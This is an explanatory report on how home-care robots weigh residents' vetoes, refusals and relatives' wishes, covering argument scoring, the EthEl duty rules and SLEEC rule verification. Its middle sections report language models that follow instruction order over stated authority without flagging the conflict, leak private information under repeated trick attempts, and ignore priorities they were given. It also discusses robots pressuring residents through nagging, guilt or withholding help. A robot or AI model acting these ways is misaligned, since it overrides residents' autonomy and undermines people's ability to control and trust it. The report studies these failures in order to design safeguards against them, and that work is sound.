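If the installer then raises Louis's reason to 1.0, the maximum, E becomes 0.5 + 0.5 − 1.0 = 0, and both options get 0.5. Even his strongest possible objection to a report about his own fall only produces a tie. If his relatives add a third reason at 0.5, perhaps that the floor is cold, or split one worry into two reasons at 0.5 each, "alert" goes back up to 0.6.

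The result also depends on where his reason goes in the diagram. Suppose he says, "I can usually get up by myself." If the installer enters this at 0.5 as a direct reason against the alert, "alert" gets 0.60. If she enters it only as a reply to the worry that he may be hurt, that worry drops from 0.5 to 0.4, but "alert" still gets 0.72. Civit and colleagues also found that direct arguments had much more influence than indirect ones. Whoever draws the diagram therefore has a lot of power over the result, even if she gives everybody equal scores.

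An installer could strengthen Louis's position by having his reason attack the alert and each of his relatives' reasons. At 1.0, it would reduce each of their two reasons to 0.25, and "alert" would fall to 0.4. But if his relatives had five such reasons, they would win again, because enough supporters or attackers can push an argument's strength close to 1 or 0, whatever its base score. Civit and colleagues call this property open-mindedness and list it among the formula's merits. It is useful when people are willing to accept the stronger case. But summing reasons can't guarantee a veto, so the robot has to apply the veto as a separate rule before it adds up the reasons.

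Yang, Zhu and colleagues (2026), in *Multi-User Large Language Model Agents*, give a general formula that keeps the two apart:

choose the action a that maximises w₁U₁(a) + w₂U₂(a) + …, provided that a is allowed

U₁(a) is how well action a serves the first person, and w₁ is that person's weight. Explicit rules about authority and privacy determine which actions are allowed. If Louis has ruled out the immediate alert, it is not allowed, no matter how many people want it or how large their weights are.

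### An adviser that ranks people last

Liao, Pardo and colleagues (2023), in *The Jiminy Advisor*, use arguments without base scores. They name their system after the cricket who advises Pinocchio. It represents everyone with a stake, including the manufacturer and the law, by a set of rules, and works out which of the resulting arguments can stand together. They reject both majority rule and a fixed ranking of the parties. When the parties conflict, the system takes three steps:

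1. It compares their arguments, since one may already defeat another.
2. It combines their rules, which can produce arguments that no party could make alone.
3. If that fails, it uses rules about which party should take precedence in this context.

The second step can be useful in a home. Suppose Louis wants the robot to call someone if he is injured, and his physiotherapist says that an hour on the floor should count as an injury. Together, these rules make the robot call after Louis has been on the floor for an hour, though neither does so alone. Louis may not have expected that result, so the robot should show it to him before acting on it.

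Even if a robot leaves ranking people until last, its decision can still depend on how values are ranked. An earlier version, *Building Jiminy Cricket* (Liao, Slavkovik and van der Torre, 2018), describes a smart home that detects a teenager smoking marijuana where this is illegal. The house can do nothing, tell the parents, or tell the parents and call the police. Two sets of arguments survive, one for calling the police and one against. To choose between them, the researchers assume a ranking of the values involved, such as legality and privacy. The house calls the police under one way of comparing the sets, but the sets tie under another. If the manufacturer of Louis's robot ranked safety above privacy, that ranking could similarly decide the fall alert without naming him or his family.

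### Leaving the choice to a model

Showing a vision-language model the scene and letting it choose would be much less work. *Robot Values* (Han, Kim and Jo, June 2026) introduced a test of how such models choose when values conflict. It contains 8,707 synthetic household scenes with 59,612 possible actions. In one scene, the robot has to choose between mopping up water in a hallway and comforting a woman who is crying there. AI models generated the scenes, the images and the reactions of the people affected. The researchers checked samples of the text and reviewed the final images.

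The ten models tested, all common in robotics, tended by default to choose actions that favoured safety or accommodated people's routines over actions that protected privacy. That tendency would be unfortunate in Louis's robot, where protecting safety and protecting privacy would mean doing opposite things.

Instructions did not reliably change a model's default choice. When told to prioritise a value that conflicted with that default, models chose a suitable action in only 13 to 25 per cent of cases, averaging about 20 per cent. The instructions had some effect, because a model that stuck to its default would have failed every time, but choosing at random would also have succeeded about 20 per cent of the time. When the requested value matched the default, the models succeeded in 65 to 80 per cent of cases. Even models that correctly identified which value an action served usually failed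 to choose that action when it conflicted with their default.

Most of these models are small, with two to eight billion parameters. After Han and colleagues trained one of them on most of their scenes, its success on conflicting instructions rose from 18 to 78 per cent in scenes it had not seen. But a robot that ignored a resident's priority in more than one case in five would still not be respecting a veto.

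Larger models are better at following stated authority, at least in text. Yang and colleagues tested 26 language models in invented workplaces where several people made conflicting requests. Claude Sonnet 5 and GPT-5.6-Sol both scored 96.9 out of 100 for choosing which requests to accept. But when requests conflicted, GPT-5.6-Sol's accuracy in carrying out the accepted ones fell from 94.2 to 86.8 per cent. Over ten rounds of conversation that included attempts to trick it, Claude Sonnet 5's privacy score fell from 99.7 to 91.1. GPT-5.6-Sol kept nearly all the secrets, but scored only 60.4 for helping people who were entitled to the information. In a home, a robot might tell a relative about Louis's falls because they kept asking, or fail to alert the person he had chosen.

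The order of the instructions can matter more than who gave them. Laddha, Pradhan and Srivastava (2026), in *Position, Role or Label?*, gave 14 open-weight models conflicting instructions on office and programming tasks. When two conflicting lines appeared in the same message, 72 to 95 per cent of the replies that followed either line followed the first. When the lines came in separate messages, only 23 to 63 per cent did. The models flagged or hedged the conflict in at most 2.9 per cent of the replies that followed one of the lines. If a home robot behaved like this, it might follow Louis's daughter-in-law instead of Louis because the software listed her message above his, and neither of them would find out that the robot had detected a conflict.

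Writing "Louis decides about his falls" at the top of the model's instructions is therefore not enough. Yang and colleagues recommend checking authority outside the model and deriving it from an explicit policy, based on ownership, delegation or consent, that people can inspect and challenge. A model can still help by turning what people say into reasons or suggesting compromises, as long as other software blocks actions the resident has ruled out.

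### Asking a person

Jiminy represents people by stored rules because they usually can't be consulted when a decision has to be made, but in a home they often can be. Louis is usually in the next room, so the robot can ask him whether to answer his daughter-in-law's message. When a decision affects several people, the robot can ask all of them and wait for their answers, provided that waiting does no harm.

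The harder problem is knowing when people would rather the robot resolved a conflict itself. In *COMMET*, Li, Peng and colleagues (2025) try to learn this from a few examples. Their system covers four kinds of conflict: an object is missing, somebody is in the way, an object is in the wrong state, or another person gives the robot an order. For each kind, the user chooses solutions to five cases and rates how urgent each case is. If someone is washing their hands at the sink the robot needs, for example, the robot could wait, speak to them, find another sink, or tell the user and wait for instructions. When a new conflict arises, a language model summarises the user's five choices and predicts which solution they would prefer.

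The system correctly classified 87 per cent of test scenes as normal or as a particular kind of conflict, but Li and colleagues give no accuracy figure for the predicted preferences. Five cases are very few, and they all come from one person, "the user", while the system treats everyone else as a possible disturbance. That may be fine when people are queuing for the sink, but if the user is the daughter-in-law who set up the robot, COMMET would learn how she likes to deal with Louis. The robot should therefore use COMMET's predictions only for small, reversible conflicts, and each resident should have their own set of answers.

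Asking carers also creates work for them. In *Stakeholder Insights for Designing In-Home Social Robots for Dementia Disorientation Detection* (2026), ten participants wanted the robot to involve a caregiver in certain situations when a person with dementia became disoriented. But seven thought that whether a household kept the system depended strongly on how much the caregiver would tolerate. A household would probably soon abandon a robot that phoned a daughter-in-law about every near-tie. The robot should ask Louis about decisions that concern his own life, and consult her when a decision affects her time.

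### Giving the resident a veto

The best approach combines several of these methods in order. The robot first removes any action that breaks a fixed limit or that the person requesting it has no authority to order. It then removes anything the resident has vetoed about their own life. Next, it weighs people's reasons for the remaining options. It asks if the result is close or a mistake would be hard to undo. For the hall light, Louis could veto having it on all night, and the robot could then compare a motion sensor with a dim lamp. Nobody has tested this combination in homes.

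People who live and work in elder care seem to support a resident's veto, with some exceptions. *Which Values Matter to Socially Assistive Robots in Elder Care Settings?* (2025) asked residents, relatives, caregivers and others about a resident who refuses to go to therapy when a robot reminds her. Every group put her autonomy ahead of her care, though all but the residents wanted the robot to try to motivate her first. A relative said of the robot, "It should motivate but not decide." Some caregivers were more worried about safety, and one thought that in certain situations a resident shouldn't go back to her room alone.

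A veto should be narrower than strict priority. It lets Louis stop the robot from reporting his fall, but it doesn't let him order a daughter-in-law to answer the alert. Amartya Sen showed that giving several people a veto over their own affairs can leave all of them worse off. Suppose a robot has time before dinner to supervise exercises for either a husband or his wife. The husband would most like nobody to exercise, but he would rather exercise himself than have his wife do it. His wife would most like him to exercise, but she would rather exercise herself than have nobody do it. He vetoes his turn, so she takes hers, although they would both have preferred him to exercise. The robot should therefore let people waive a veto, and it can suggest a swap if they have agreed to share their preferences.

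The main burden of Louis's veto falls on other people. If he blocks the alert, his daughters-in-law lose the chance to help him early, when it might take only ten minutes. They will worry more, and others may blame them if he is badly hurt. These effects don't entitle the robot to ignore a competent refusal, but they do give Louis a reason to be open about it. Before he switches the alert off, the robot can point out that the person who normally answers it will take silence to mean he is fine, and offer to tell that person it is off.

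## Responding when a resident refuses

When a resident refuses something, the robot can accept the answer, ask why, remind her later, offer an alternative, tell somebody or go ahead anyway. The right choice depends partly on why she refused. A woman who waves away a pill may not want the drug, may be on the telephone, or may have felt sick after yesterday's dose. A robot that recorded all of these as the same refusal would miss the reason, which a carer could learn by asking.

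### A robot that scores its duties

The computer scientist Michael Anderson and the philosopher Susan Leigh Anderson designed EthEl, short for "ethical eldercare robot", to remind people to take their medicines and decide when to report that they haven't. *Robot Be Good* (Anderson and Anderson, 2010) describes a first version on Nao, a small humanoid robot. It could find and talk to the patient, bring the medicine, and email an overseer, usually a doctor.

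When a resident refuses medicine, the robot weighs three duties: to prevent harm, to do good and to respect the resident's autonomy. This approach comes from the philosopher W. D. Ross, who held that people have several duties, each binding unless another outweighs it. The doctor enters when the medicine is due, the most harm that missing it could do and how many hours that harm would take to develop, along with similar figures for the medicine's benefit. The robot adjusts its score for each duty as time passes, so it may accept a refusal at ten o'clock but report it at two.

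Anderson and Anderson, in *Toward ethical intelligent autonomous healthcare agents*, give a rule for notifying the overseer. Each action scores from −1 to +1 on preventing harm, −2 to +2 on doing good and −1 to +1 on respecting autonomy. A negative score means that the action violates the duty. The robot compares two actions by subtracting one set of scores from the other. An action is preferable if it passes any one of these tests:

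1. It scores at least 1 point higher on preventing harm.
2. It scores at least 3 points higher on doing good.
3. It scores no more than 1 point lower on preventing harm, no more than 3 points lower on doing good and no more than 1 point lower on autonomy.

Suppose a patient refuses a medicine that would only make him a little more comfortable. On these scales, the scores would be:

| | Preventing harm | Doing good | Respecting autonomy |
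|---|---|---|---|
| Notify | 0 | +1 | −1 |
| Don't notify | 0 | −1 | +1 |
| Difference | 0 | +2 | −2 |

Notifying fails all three tests. It prevents no extra harm, its advantage of 2 on doing good is too small, and it scores 2 points lower on autonomy. Not notifying passes the third test, so the robot accepts the refusal. If the medicine would do him a lot of good, the scores in the middle column become +2 and −2. That difference of 4 passes the second test, so the robot notifies the doctor. If missing the medicine would harm him, notifying might score +1 on preventing harm and not notifying −1, which passes the first test.

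EthEl also appears in an imagined day at an assisted living facility. A resident who is chatting says he will take his comfort medicine later, and the robot accepts this and continues its rounds. A doctor has indicated that he will soon be in a lot of pain without the medicine, so the robot eventually reminds him again. When he ignores the reminder, the robot explains why it can't accept another delay, gets no answer and tells a nurse. It has treated his silence as a refusal, although he may have been too deep in conversation to take in what it said.

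### Learning the rule from ethicists

*GenEth* (Anderson and Anderson, 2014) derives such rules from ethicists' judgements. An ethicist describes a case, scores the features that matter and says which action is right. The program starts with a rule so loose that it ranks every action above every other. The program then tightens the rule until it rejects all the wrong answers and still accepts all the right ones, adding another test whenever one isn't enough.

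Three cases are enough to reproduce the medication rule. In the comfort case, the robot should not notify. Notifying scores 2 points lower on autonomy, so GenEth rules it out by allowing a loss of at most 1 point. In the second case, the robot should notify to prevent harm, but the rule so far gives the wrong answer. GenEth therefore limits the permitted loss on preventing harm to 1 point and adds a test that accepts a gain of at least 1. The third case, which has a large benefit at stake, leads to similar changes for doing good. The gain must be at least 3 there, because notifying in the comfort case gains 2 points on doing good and the robot must still accept that refusal.

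If two cases have the same scores but opposite verdicts, GenEth detects the contradiction, and the ethicist has to add a missing feature or use a wider scale. People can also trace the robot's decision back to a test, and the test back to the cases it came from.

The rule has a serious weakness because its first test ignores autonomy. If notifying scores 2 points higher on preventing harm, the robot notifies however firmly the patient has refused. If it scores exactly 1 point higher, both actions can pass a test, because not notifying may still pass the third. GenEth treats this as a tie, so the robot could do either.

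GenEth's designers checked its rules with an "Ethical Turing Test", which compares the program's choices with those of ethicists facing the same dilemmas. Five ethicists each answered 28 questions on medication reminders, refused treatment, search and rescue, and assisted driving. They agreed with the program in 123 of 140 answers, or 88 per cent, and a majority agreed with it on every question. But 60 per cent of the questions were cases the program had learned from, and one of the ethicists worked on the project and agreed every time. Without that ethicist's answers, agreement was 95 out of 112, or 85 per cent.

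The most contested subject was whether a health worker should try again to persuade a patient who has refused treatment. Anderson and Anderson say in *Toward Ensuring Ethical Behavior from Autonomous Systems* (2015) that machines shouldn't make decisions on which ethicists have no consensus. By that standard, a robot should probably leave many refusals to people. The test also included no patients and didn't show whether a robot could correctly score a refusal in a resident's home.

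### What later work changed

Anderson, Anderson and Berenz (2018) later ran the method on a simulated and a real eldercare robot. Critics have mainly questioned whose judgements the rule represents and what counts as autonomy under it.

In *Toward Non-Intuition-Based Machine Ethics*, Hooker and Kim (2018) doubt that ethicists' intuitions are reliable enough to train a machine. They also quote an earlier rule that a health worker should challenge a patient's decision if it isn't fully autonomous and accepting it would cause any harm or a severe loss of benefit. "Challenge" originally meant trying again to change the patient's mind. EthEl notifies the overseer instead, and the 2010 version assumes that the patient is competent. So a rule meant to allow another conversation with a patient who might be confused or frightened came to allow reporting a competent patient for making up his own mind.

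In *A Softwaremodule for an Ethical Elder Care Robot*, Misselhorn (2019) objects that the three duties leave out privacy and dignity, and that the same rule applies to everyone. She would first interview people who receive care about what matters to them. Each user would then choose between options in a series of care scenarios, and the robot would build a profile of that person's values and keep adjusting it. If a user ranked autonomy highly and wasn't very worried about accidents, the robot would intervene less obtrusively when that user sat still for a long time.

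Misselhorn reports no trial of this design. A resident's profile could sensibly set how often the robot reminds her, but the robot shouldn't use it to decide whether her refusal counts. A resident who usually puts her health first may still mean it when she refuses a particular tablet.

### From reminding to withholding help

A robot can move from helping a resident remember to making her comply without anyone noticing the change.

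| Response | What the robot does | When it becomes an override |
|---|---|---|
| Reminding | Mentions something she may have forgotten | She has told it to stop, and it reminds her again |
| Persuading | Gives honest reasons that she can weigh and reject | She has said she won't discuss it, and it carries on |
| Pressuring | Makes refusing unpleasant, through nagging, guilt or threats | At the first such step after a clear no |
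| Withholding help | Holds back one thing she wants until she does another | She has asked for help with her own life, and the robot could safely give it |

Pressure is the hardest to detect afterwards because it often ends with the resident saying yes. If the robot reminds Marie to walk every five minutes until she gets up, its records will show that she agreed, so they should also show how many times it asked. Withholding help can also be a form of pressure. A robot that won't bring Marie's water until she has walked to the window is using her thirst to change her mind, whereas a robot that can't carry water isn't pressuring her.

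Persuasion also needs a limit now that robots can run language models, because chatbots can shift people's opinions in experiments and a robot in the room may have even more influence. Hanson, Briggs and colleagues reviewed research on talking robots in *Stealing Is Wrong... and Too Hard to Pull Off Successfully* (2025) and argued that these robots are unusually persuasive compared with other technologies.

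Limiting how many times a robot can remind a resident to take a tablet isn't enough, since a robot allowed only two reminders could still wear down her objections in one long conversation. After she refuses, it should give the main reason for taking it once, along with any important drawback such as a side effect, and then stop unless she asks for more. It shouldn't pressure her by telling her how upset her granddaughter would be.

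### Telling someone else about a refusal

EthEl's rule treats notifying the supervisor as reducing the patient's autonomy. Hooker and Kim disagree, arguing that even if the patient doesn't want the supervisor to know, telling her doesn't in itself stop him from doing anything he planned to do. Notifying her would violate his autonomy if it led to a restriction, such as a loss of privileges, to which he hadn't given informed consent. His consent is genuine only if he understands the consequences and has a realistic alternative to agreeing.

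Louis's family took away his walking sticks to prevent falls, so a report that he had refused help after another fall could easily lead them to take away something else. A report can also interfere with a resident's plans without leading to any restriction. For example, she may want to discuss a side effect with her doctor before her daughter hears about it, and the robot would prevent that by telling the daughter first.

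Reporting can also make the information less reliable. Marie already misleads her nurse about walking. If she knew the robot reported every refused tablet, she might accept them all and put some in the bin. The doctor would then see a perfect record and might conclude that the dose was too low.

It also matters who receives the report. In an assisted living facility, the overseer may be a nurse whose job includes managing medicines. At home, it may be a relative, who can't change the prescription but could start an argument about it. Current products already involve choices about whom to notify. According to Berlinger et al. (2026), the tabletop robot ElliQ can keep track of a user's medications and notify a caregiver if the user isn't feeling well.

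Family members can also pressure a resident through the robot. Moharana, Panduro and colleagues (2019) spent six months designing robots with support groups for dementia carers. One suggested role for the robot was to tell the person with dementia things they didn't want to hear, for example about diet or medication, to reduce the carer's emotional labour. This might spare a daughter a nightly quarrel with her mother. But if the message comes from the daughter, the robot should say so, because her mother may want to answer her.

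The robot should explain its rules for reporting missed doses before the first dose, when nothing is in dispute. During a refusal, "If you don't take this, I'll tell your daughter" is a threat even when it is true. If the resident agrees, the robot can report that she hasn't taken a dose, and it should let her add her reason.

A competent resident who agrees to have a robot's help at home should remain free to refuse both a vital drug and any report of that refusal. He could then die without anyone knowing that he had stopped taking it, but this was also possible before the robot arrived, when he could have left the tablets in their box. If a formal carer delegates giving medicines to a robot, any duty to record refusals should be part of what the resident agrees to.

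### How much control people want

EthEl's rule gives the robot more power to act against a patient's wishes as the possible harm increases, but people may want the opposite. In *Preserving Sense of Agency*, Yang, Patel and colleagues (2025) surveyed 21 people recruited at an American university. The participants watched a 90-second video of a Stretch robot and read about four versions of it. One acted by itself on the manufacturer's program, one learned from the user's demonstrations, one was operated remotely by a professional, and one was steered by the user with a remote control.

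Participants answered six questions, on a scale from 1 to 5, about how much in control they would feel with each robot. The researchers' statistical model predicted a score of 3.4 for the robot the user steered, 2.5 for the one the user taught and 1.5 for the one running the manufacturer's program. For the remote operator's robot, it predicted about 1.4, or 2.6 if the user trusted the operator. Involving a third party therefore reduced people's sense of control more than having the robot act by itself.

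The participants then ranked the four robots for eight household tasks, six of which the researchers analysed. For watering plants and fetching the mail, they mostly preferred the two robots that acted by themselves. For feeding the dog or playing a board game with an ill mother, they most often chose to steer the robot. They overwhelmingly chose to steer it for the two riskiest tasks, making a snack for a child with allergies and fetching their own prescribed medicine after surgery. The robot running the manufacturer's program ranked last for both of these tasks.

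The 21 participants were all aged 18 to 34, 18 were women, and none used the robots. Some worried that they wouldn't steer well, which would be a bigger problem for a resident with a tremor. They were also choosing how to get a task done, not whether to refuse it. Still, the results suggest that a resident may want more say over the heart drug than over the plants. Teaching the robot in advance how to respond when she refuses could give her some of that control without requiring her to steer it.

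### When the robot declines a request

Sometimes the robot is the one that refuses. Hanson and colleagues ran an online experiment on which reasons it should give. They showed 97 Americans videos of someone ordering a Nao robot to push, drop or throw a cup onto a sleeping woman. The cup was empty, full of water or full of hot coffee, and each participant saw three of the nine combinations. For each, they chose among four refusals, in which the robot gave no reason, said the act would be wrong, stated its chance of failing, or gave both reasons. The stated chance of failing was 10 per cent for pushing, 50 per cent for dropping and 100 per cent for throwing.

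| Reason in the preferred refusal | Choices out of 291 |
|---|---|
| It would be wrong | 132 |
| It would be wrong, plus the robot's chance of failing | 126 |
| The robot's chance of failing | 13 |
| None | 20 |

Nearly nine in ten choices included the moral reason, and neither the contents of the cup nor the difficulty of the action made a difference. Some people thought mentioning the robot's limits weakened the moral point. Others thought it would help users understand the robot or discourage them from asking again.

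Every request in the experiment would have wronged somebody else, and participants rated even the empty cup 4.7 out of 7 for wrongness. A resident's requests rarely wrong anyone else. If Marie asks for tea, the robot should say that it can't carry hot drinks and offer cold water. If Louis asks for whisky and the manufacturer has forbidden alcohol, the robot should tell him that the rule is the manufacturer's, without lecturing him that his drink is wrong or pretending that it can't carry it. A moral reason would be appropriate if a resident asked the robot to record a visitor secretly.

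### A response ladder

The ladder below is a proposal that nobody has tested in homes. It assumes the resident has the capacity to make the decision. She can skip to the last step at any point by asking for help, and the robot never uses force. A missed lunch can be dangerous for someone who takes insulin, so she and her doctor might agree to treat lunch like the heart drug. A fallen person who doesn't answer hasn't refused help, so that situation needs a separate rule.

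| Refusal and rung | What the robot does | Evidence needed to go further | How the resident can stop it |
|---|---|---|---|
| **Lunch 1** | Asks once whether she would like something else or would rather eat later | She says "later" or "not that" | Says she doesn't want lunch |
| **Lunch 2** | Offers food once more, at the time or of the kind she chose | She has skipped lunch for several days, which is unusual for her | Tells it not to mention food again that day |
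| **Lunch 3** | Tells her what it has noticed and offers to contact someone | She agrees and chooses the person | Declines, and the robot drops the subject for a week |
| **Lunch 4** | Reads her the message, then sends it | None, because a person now takes over | Cancels the message before it goes |
| **Heart drug 1** | Checks that she heard, and asks whether she means "not now" or "not today" | She postpones it or doesn't answer; after a clear no, the robot skips to rung 3 | Says "not today", which ends the reminders for that dose |
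| **Heart drug 2** | Reminds her once more, within the time her doctor has set for a late dose | She still hasn't taken it and hasn't asked for silence | Silences the reminder |
| **Heart drug 3** | Gives the doctor's reason once, asks about side effects and offers to call a pharmacist | The time for a late dose has passed, her doctor has marked the drug as one where a missed dose matters, and she has already agreed to reports | Says she doesn't want to discuss it, or withdraws her agreement to reports |
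| **Heart drug 4** | Shows her the report, then sends it to her doctor and nobody else | None, because the doctor now decides whether to contact her | Cancels the report; the robot offers to tell the doctor that reporting is off |
| **Fall 1** | Asks Louis whether he is hurt and wants help up, and keeps its arm away if he says no | He is still on the floor after a few minutes | Tells it to leave him alone until the alert is due |
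| **Fall 2** | Offers a firm chair to push against, a blanket or the telephone | He is still on the floor shortly before the fifteen minutes he agreed to | Declines any or all of them |
| **Fall 3** | Tells him whom it is about to call, and when | Fifteen minutes have passed and he hasn't suspended the alert | Gets up, or suspends the alert for a period he states |
| **Fall 4** | Calls the person he named and lets him speak to them | None, because Louis and that person now decide what to do | Tells them not to come; the robot still doesn't lift him unless he asks |

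## Checking the robot's rules before use

Louis's robot now has a permission table, a ladder of responses to refusals and a growing set of learned habits. Each rule may be sensible by itself, but two of them can require opposite actions in the same situation. Engineers can search for these conflicts before the robot goes into a home if the rules are written in a form that a computer can analyse.

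One such form is the SLEEC rule, named after the social, legal, ethical, empathetic and cultural requirements it can express. A rule has the form "when this happens, then do that", and may add a deadline ("within") and exceptions ("unless"). Getir Yaman, Ribeiro and colleagues (2025) worked with lawyers, ethicists, sociologists and psychologists to develop a language for these rules, which they describe in *Specification, validation and verification of social, legal, ethical, empathetic and cultural requirements*. The language distinguishes events, which happen at an instant, like a smoke alarm going off, from measures, which are facts the robot can look up whenever it needs to, like whether someone is busy. Event names start with a capital letter and measure names with a small one.

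### From a principle to a rule

*Social, Legal, Ethical, Empathetic and Cultural Norm Operationalisation for AI Agents* (Calinescu, Cavalcanti and colleagues, 2026) sets out five stages for turning principles into a working robot. Developers list the robot's capabilities, gather the rules it should follow, check those rules for faults, build the robot to follow them and verify that it does. If a stage fails, they return to an earlier one. If nothing fixes the problem, they cancel the robot, which Calinescu and colleagues count as a good outcome.

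One example is ALMI, a prototype that runs on a TIAGo robot and supports a person with mild cognitive and physical impairments. It helps the person cook a simple pasta dish and calls for help after a fall or a fire. The project team chose these tasks with potential users and their carers at an Alzheimer's centre in Barcelona.

In the first stage, the team lists what the robot can detect and do. Some capabilities create ethical problems, as a camera does for privacy, while others are needed to solve them. For example, a robot that can tell when someone is unwell also needs a way to summon help. ALMI's list includes detecting a person on the floor and calling emergency support. After considering the ethical frameworks, the researchers added a capability to check whether the person assents to the call.

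That addition matters in the second stage, elicitation. No sensor detects autonomy, so the team chooses a proxy, something the robot can detect that stands in for the principle. For autonomy they chose assent, which the robot checks through voice recognition and stores as a measure, humanAssents, that is either true or false. Three sample rules came out of this stage:

| Rule | When | Then | Unless |
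|---|---|---|---|
| **R1** | MealTime | InformUser within 10 minutes | The user is occupied, in which case the robot reminds them later |
| **R2** | SmokeDetectorAlarm | CallEmergencySupport within 2 minutes | No exceptions |
| **R3** | HumanOnFloor | CallEmergencySupport within 4 minutes | The person does not assent, in which case the robot must not call for 4 minutes |

"Respect autonomy" has become "check assent", which engineers can test but which leaves out much of what makes a choice someone's own. A person can assent without understanding what will happen, or because a relative is standing over him. R3 also treats silence as refusal, since humanAssents is false in both cases.

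The protection in R3 also expires. The language requires a time limit on every ban so that no rule disables an action permanently. After four minutes, R3 neither requires nor forbids a call. Louis agreed to an alert after fifteen minutes, but the robot could call at minute five, while he was still telling it not to, without breaking R3.

The robot might also ignore Louis if he changed his mind. *Analyzing and Debugging Normative Requirements via Satisfiability Checking* (Feng, Townsend and colleagues, 2024) checks such rules using a logic in which the robot reads a measure at the moment of the trigger. If Louis refused help when he fell and asked for it two minutes later, R3 would still forbid the call for another two minutes. A new rule requiring the robot to call when he asks would conflict with R3, so the team would have to rewrite R3.

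### A fall followed by a smoke alarm

The third stage checks the rules for faults, such as the serious conflict between R2 and R3. Calinescu and colleagues set R3's ban at four minutes in their table of rules but treat it as three when they explain the conflict. The calculation below uses the rule's four minutes.

Suppose a resident falls at minute 0 and does not assent. R3 forbids any emergency call until minute 4. If the smoke alarm sounds at minute a, R2 requires a call by minute a + 2. The robot cannot obey both rules if that deadline falls within the ban:

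a + 2 < 4, so a < 2

| Smoke alarm sounds | Call due by | With a four-minute ban | With a one-minute ban |
|---|---|---|---|
| Minute 1 | Minute 3 | Impossible | Possible from minute 1 |
| Minute 3 | Minute 5 | Possible only from minute 4 | Possible from minute 3 |

The robot therefore cannot comply if an alarm sounds in the first two minutes after the fall. With a three-minute ban, this would happen only if the alarm sounded in the first minute. Calinescu and colleagues suggest cutting the ban to one minute, which removes the conflict because an alarm after the fall would always leave at least one minute in which the robot may call.

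This is a poor tradeoff for the resident, though, because his refusal now counts for one minute instead of four after every fall, even when there is no smoke. If the alarm sounds just after he falls, the robot must still wait out that minute. And the shorter ban doesn't help if the alarm comes first. Suppose the resident falls a minute and a half after the alarm and refuses help, and the robot has not yet called. The ban then lasts until two and a half minutes after the alarm, but the robot must call within two. A robot that called as soon as it heard the alarm would avoid this conflict, but R2 doesn't require that.

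The rules conflict only because they use one event, CallEmergencySupport, for two different calls. If the robot could report a fire separately from a fall, R2 could require the fire call while R3 banned only the fall call. The conflict would disappear whichever came first, and Louis could have his fifteen minutes. The team would need to return to the first stage to add this capability, which their process allows.

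### The four faults and the tools that find them

Conflict is one of four kinds of fault that the tools look for:

| Fault | What it means | Example |
|---|---|---|
| **Conflict** | In some situation, the robot cannot obey all its rules | The smoke alarm sounds soon after a refused fall call |
| **Over-restriction** | The rules prevent something the robot is there to do | The robot may not call for an unconscious person |
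| **Insufficiency** | The robot could obey every rule and still do something unacceptable | R1 to R3 would let it tell a neighbour about Louis's fall |
| **Redundancy** | A rule adds nothing because the others already require the same behaviour | Two rules together already make the robot open the curtains in time |

The example of over-restriction comes from R3. An unconscious person can't assent, so for four minutes the rule forbids the robot to call for help, and it never requires a call afterwards. To fix this, Calinescu and colleagues add a measure called userResponsive. The robot asks "Are you okay?" and checks for a response, and the ban applies only if the person responds but does not assent. A resident who was awake but too annoyed to answer would count as unresponsive, so the robot would call for help. An unwanted call is a safer mistake than failing to call for someone who is unconscious,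 but somebody should warn residents about it beforehand.

The order of the checks affects the results. *Normative Requirements Operationalization with Large Language Models* (2024) recommends resolving conflicts first, because the analysis of insufficiency and over-restriction leaves out any situation where the rules conflict. Redundancy comes last, since it does the least harm.

Two main tools check the rules for conflicts and redundancies. SLEEC-TK translates the rules into tock-CSP, a mathematical notation in which an event called "tock" marks each unit of time. A model checker, a program that explores every possible run of a model, then compares the rules in pairs. Getir Yaman and colleagues applied the method to a firefighting drone and a robot that helps people dress, which shows that it can handle quite different machines.

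LEGOS-SLEEC translates the whole set of rules into logic and searches for a sequence of events that satisfies it, so it can find faults that involve more than two rules. In one of Feng and colleagues' examples, a rule requires the robot to open the curtains within 30 minutes of a request unless the user is underdressed. A second rule makes the same request trigger a signal, with the same exception, and a third requires the robot to open the curtains within 20 minutes of that signal. The second and third rules together make the first redundant, though neither does so alone.

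To check for insufficiency, people must write each behaviour that worries them as a "concern", and LEGOS-SLEEC looks for a way for that behaviour to occur without breaking a rule. They also list what the robot must remain able to do, so that the tool can check for over-restriction.

Feng and colleagues tested LEGOS-SLEEC on 233 rules from nine projects, including ALMI, a dressing robot and a self-driving car. Eight people had written the rules and reviewed them by hand. Three were engineers, and the other five worked in law, ethics, philosophy, psychology and safety analysis. The tool still found 20 conflicts, eight redundancies, two cases of over-restriction and 38 of insufficiency. That makes 68 problems, although the paper's abstract gives 62. ALMI's 39 rules contained three of the conflicts. The tool analysed each project in less than a minute on a laptop.

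The conflicts would have been hard to find by reading the rules, because each involved two or three rules and arose only when two or three measures, out of 20 to 33, had particular values. Insufficiency took more discussion, because the tool can show that something is possible but not whether it is wrong. For example, the reviewers had to argue over whether patients should be able to disconnect sensors that tracked their health. None of the eight reviewers was a resident or carer, though a resident might have had strong views on that question. All eight were authors of the paper, but they had not developed the tool.

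The reports from such tools can be hard to read. *Tool for Supporting Debugging and Understanding of Normative Requirements Using LLMs* (2025) uses a language model to explain SLEEC-TK's output to people without technical training. In *LEGOS-SLEEC*, Kolyakov, Marsso and colleagues (2025) instead removed irrelevant measures from the reports, which cut the number of values shown for conflicts by more than 80 per cent. A philosopher, a psychologist, a doctor and a software engineer all resolved faults faster with the new version. But each person worked on different faults with the two versions, and the new one also autocompleted their code, so the clearer reports may explain only part of the improvement.

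### Building the robot and proving that it complies

In the fourth stage, engineers connect the rules to the robot. They link HumanOnFloor to a fall detector and humanAssents to the result of a short conversation. They label examples in the training data as following or breaking the rules. They also install guardrails, software that blocks forbidden actions while the robot is running.

Calinescu and colleagues describe a sensible guardrail that lets a smoke alarm take priority over the ban on calls, but their revised R3 doesn't include this priority. Anyone building a robot from these rules should add it and run the checks again, because otherwise the rules checked will be slightly different from the ones the robot follows.

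In the fifth stage, the engineers verify the design. They draw the robot's control software as a diagram in RoboChart, and a model checker searches for any run in which the design breaks a rule. In one ALMI example, the engineers had mistakenly let the robot finish its current task before responding to an emergency. The model checker produced a run in which a person fell while the robot was fetching ingredients. The robot carried on for three minutes before abandoning the errand, then took two more to get the person's assent and call, exceeding R3's four-minute limit. Testing might have missed this mistake because a tester might never have staged a fall at that point in the recipe.

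If the model checker finds no such run, the engineers have a proof, but it covers only the model of the robot and the rules as written. The language assumes that a measure such as humanAssents always has an immediate answer. In a real home, the robot has to get that answer from a man who may be lying face down without his hearing aid. The proof doesn't show that the robot would hear him correctly or that four minutes was the right limit.

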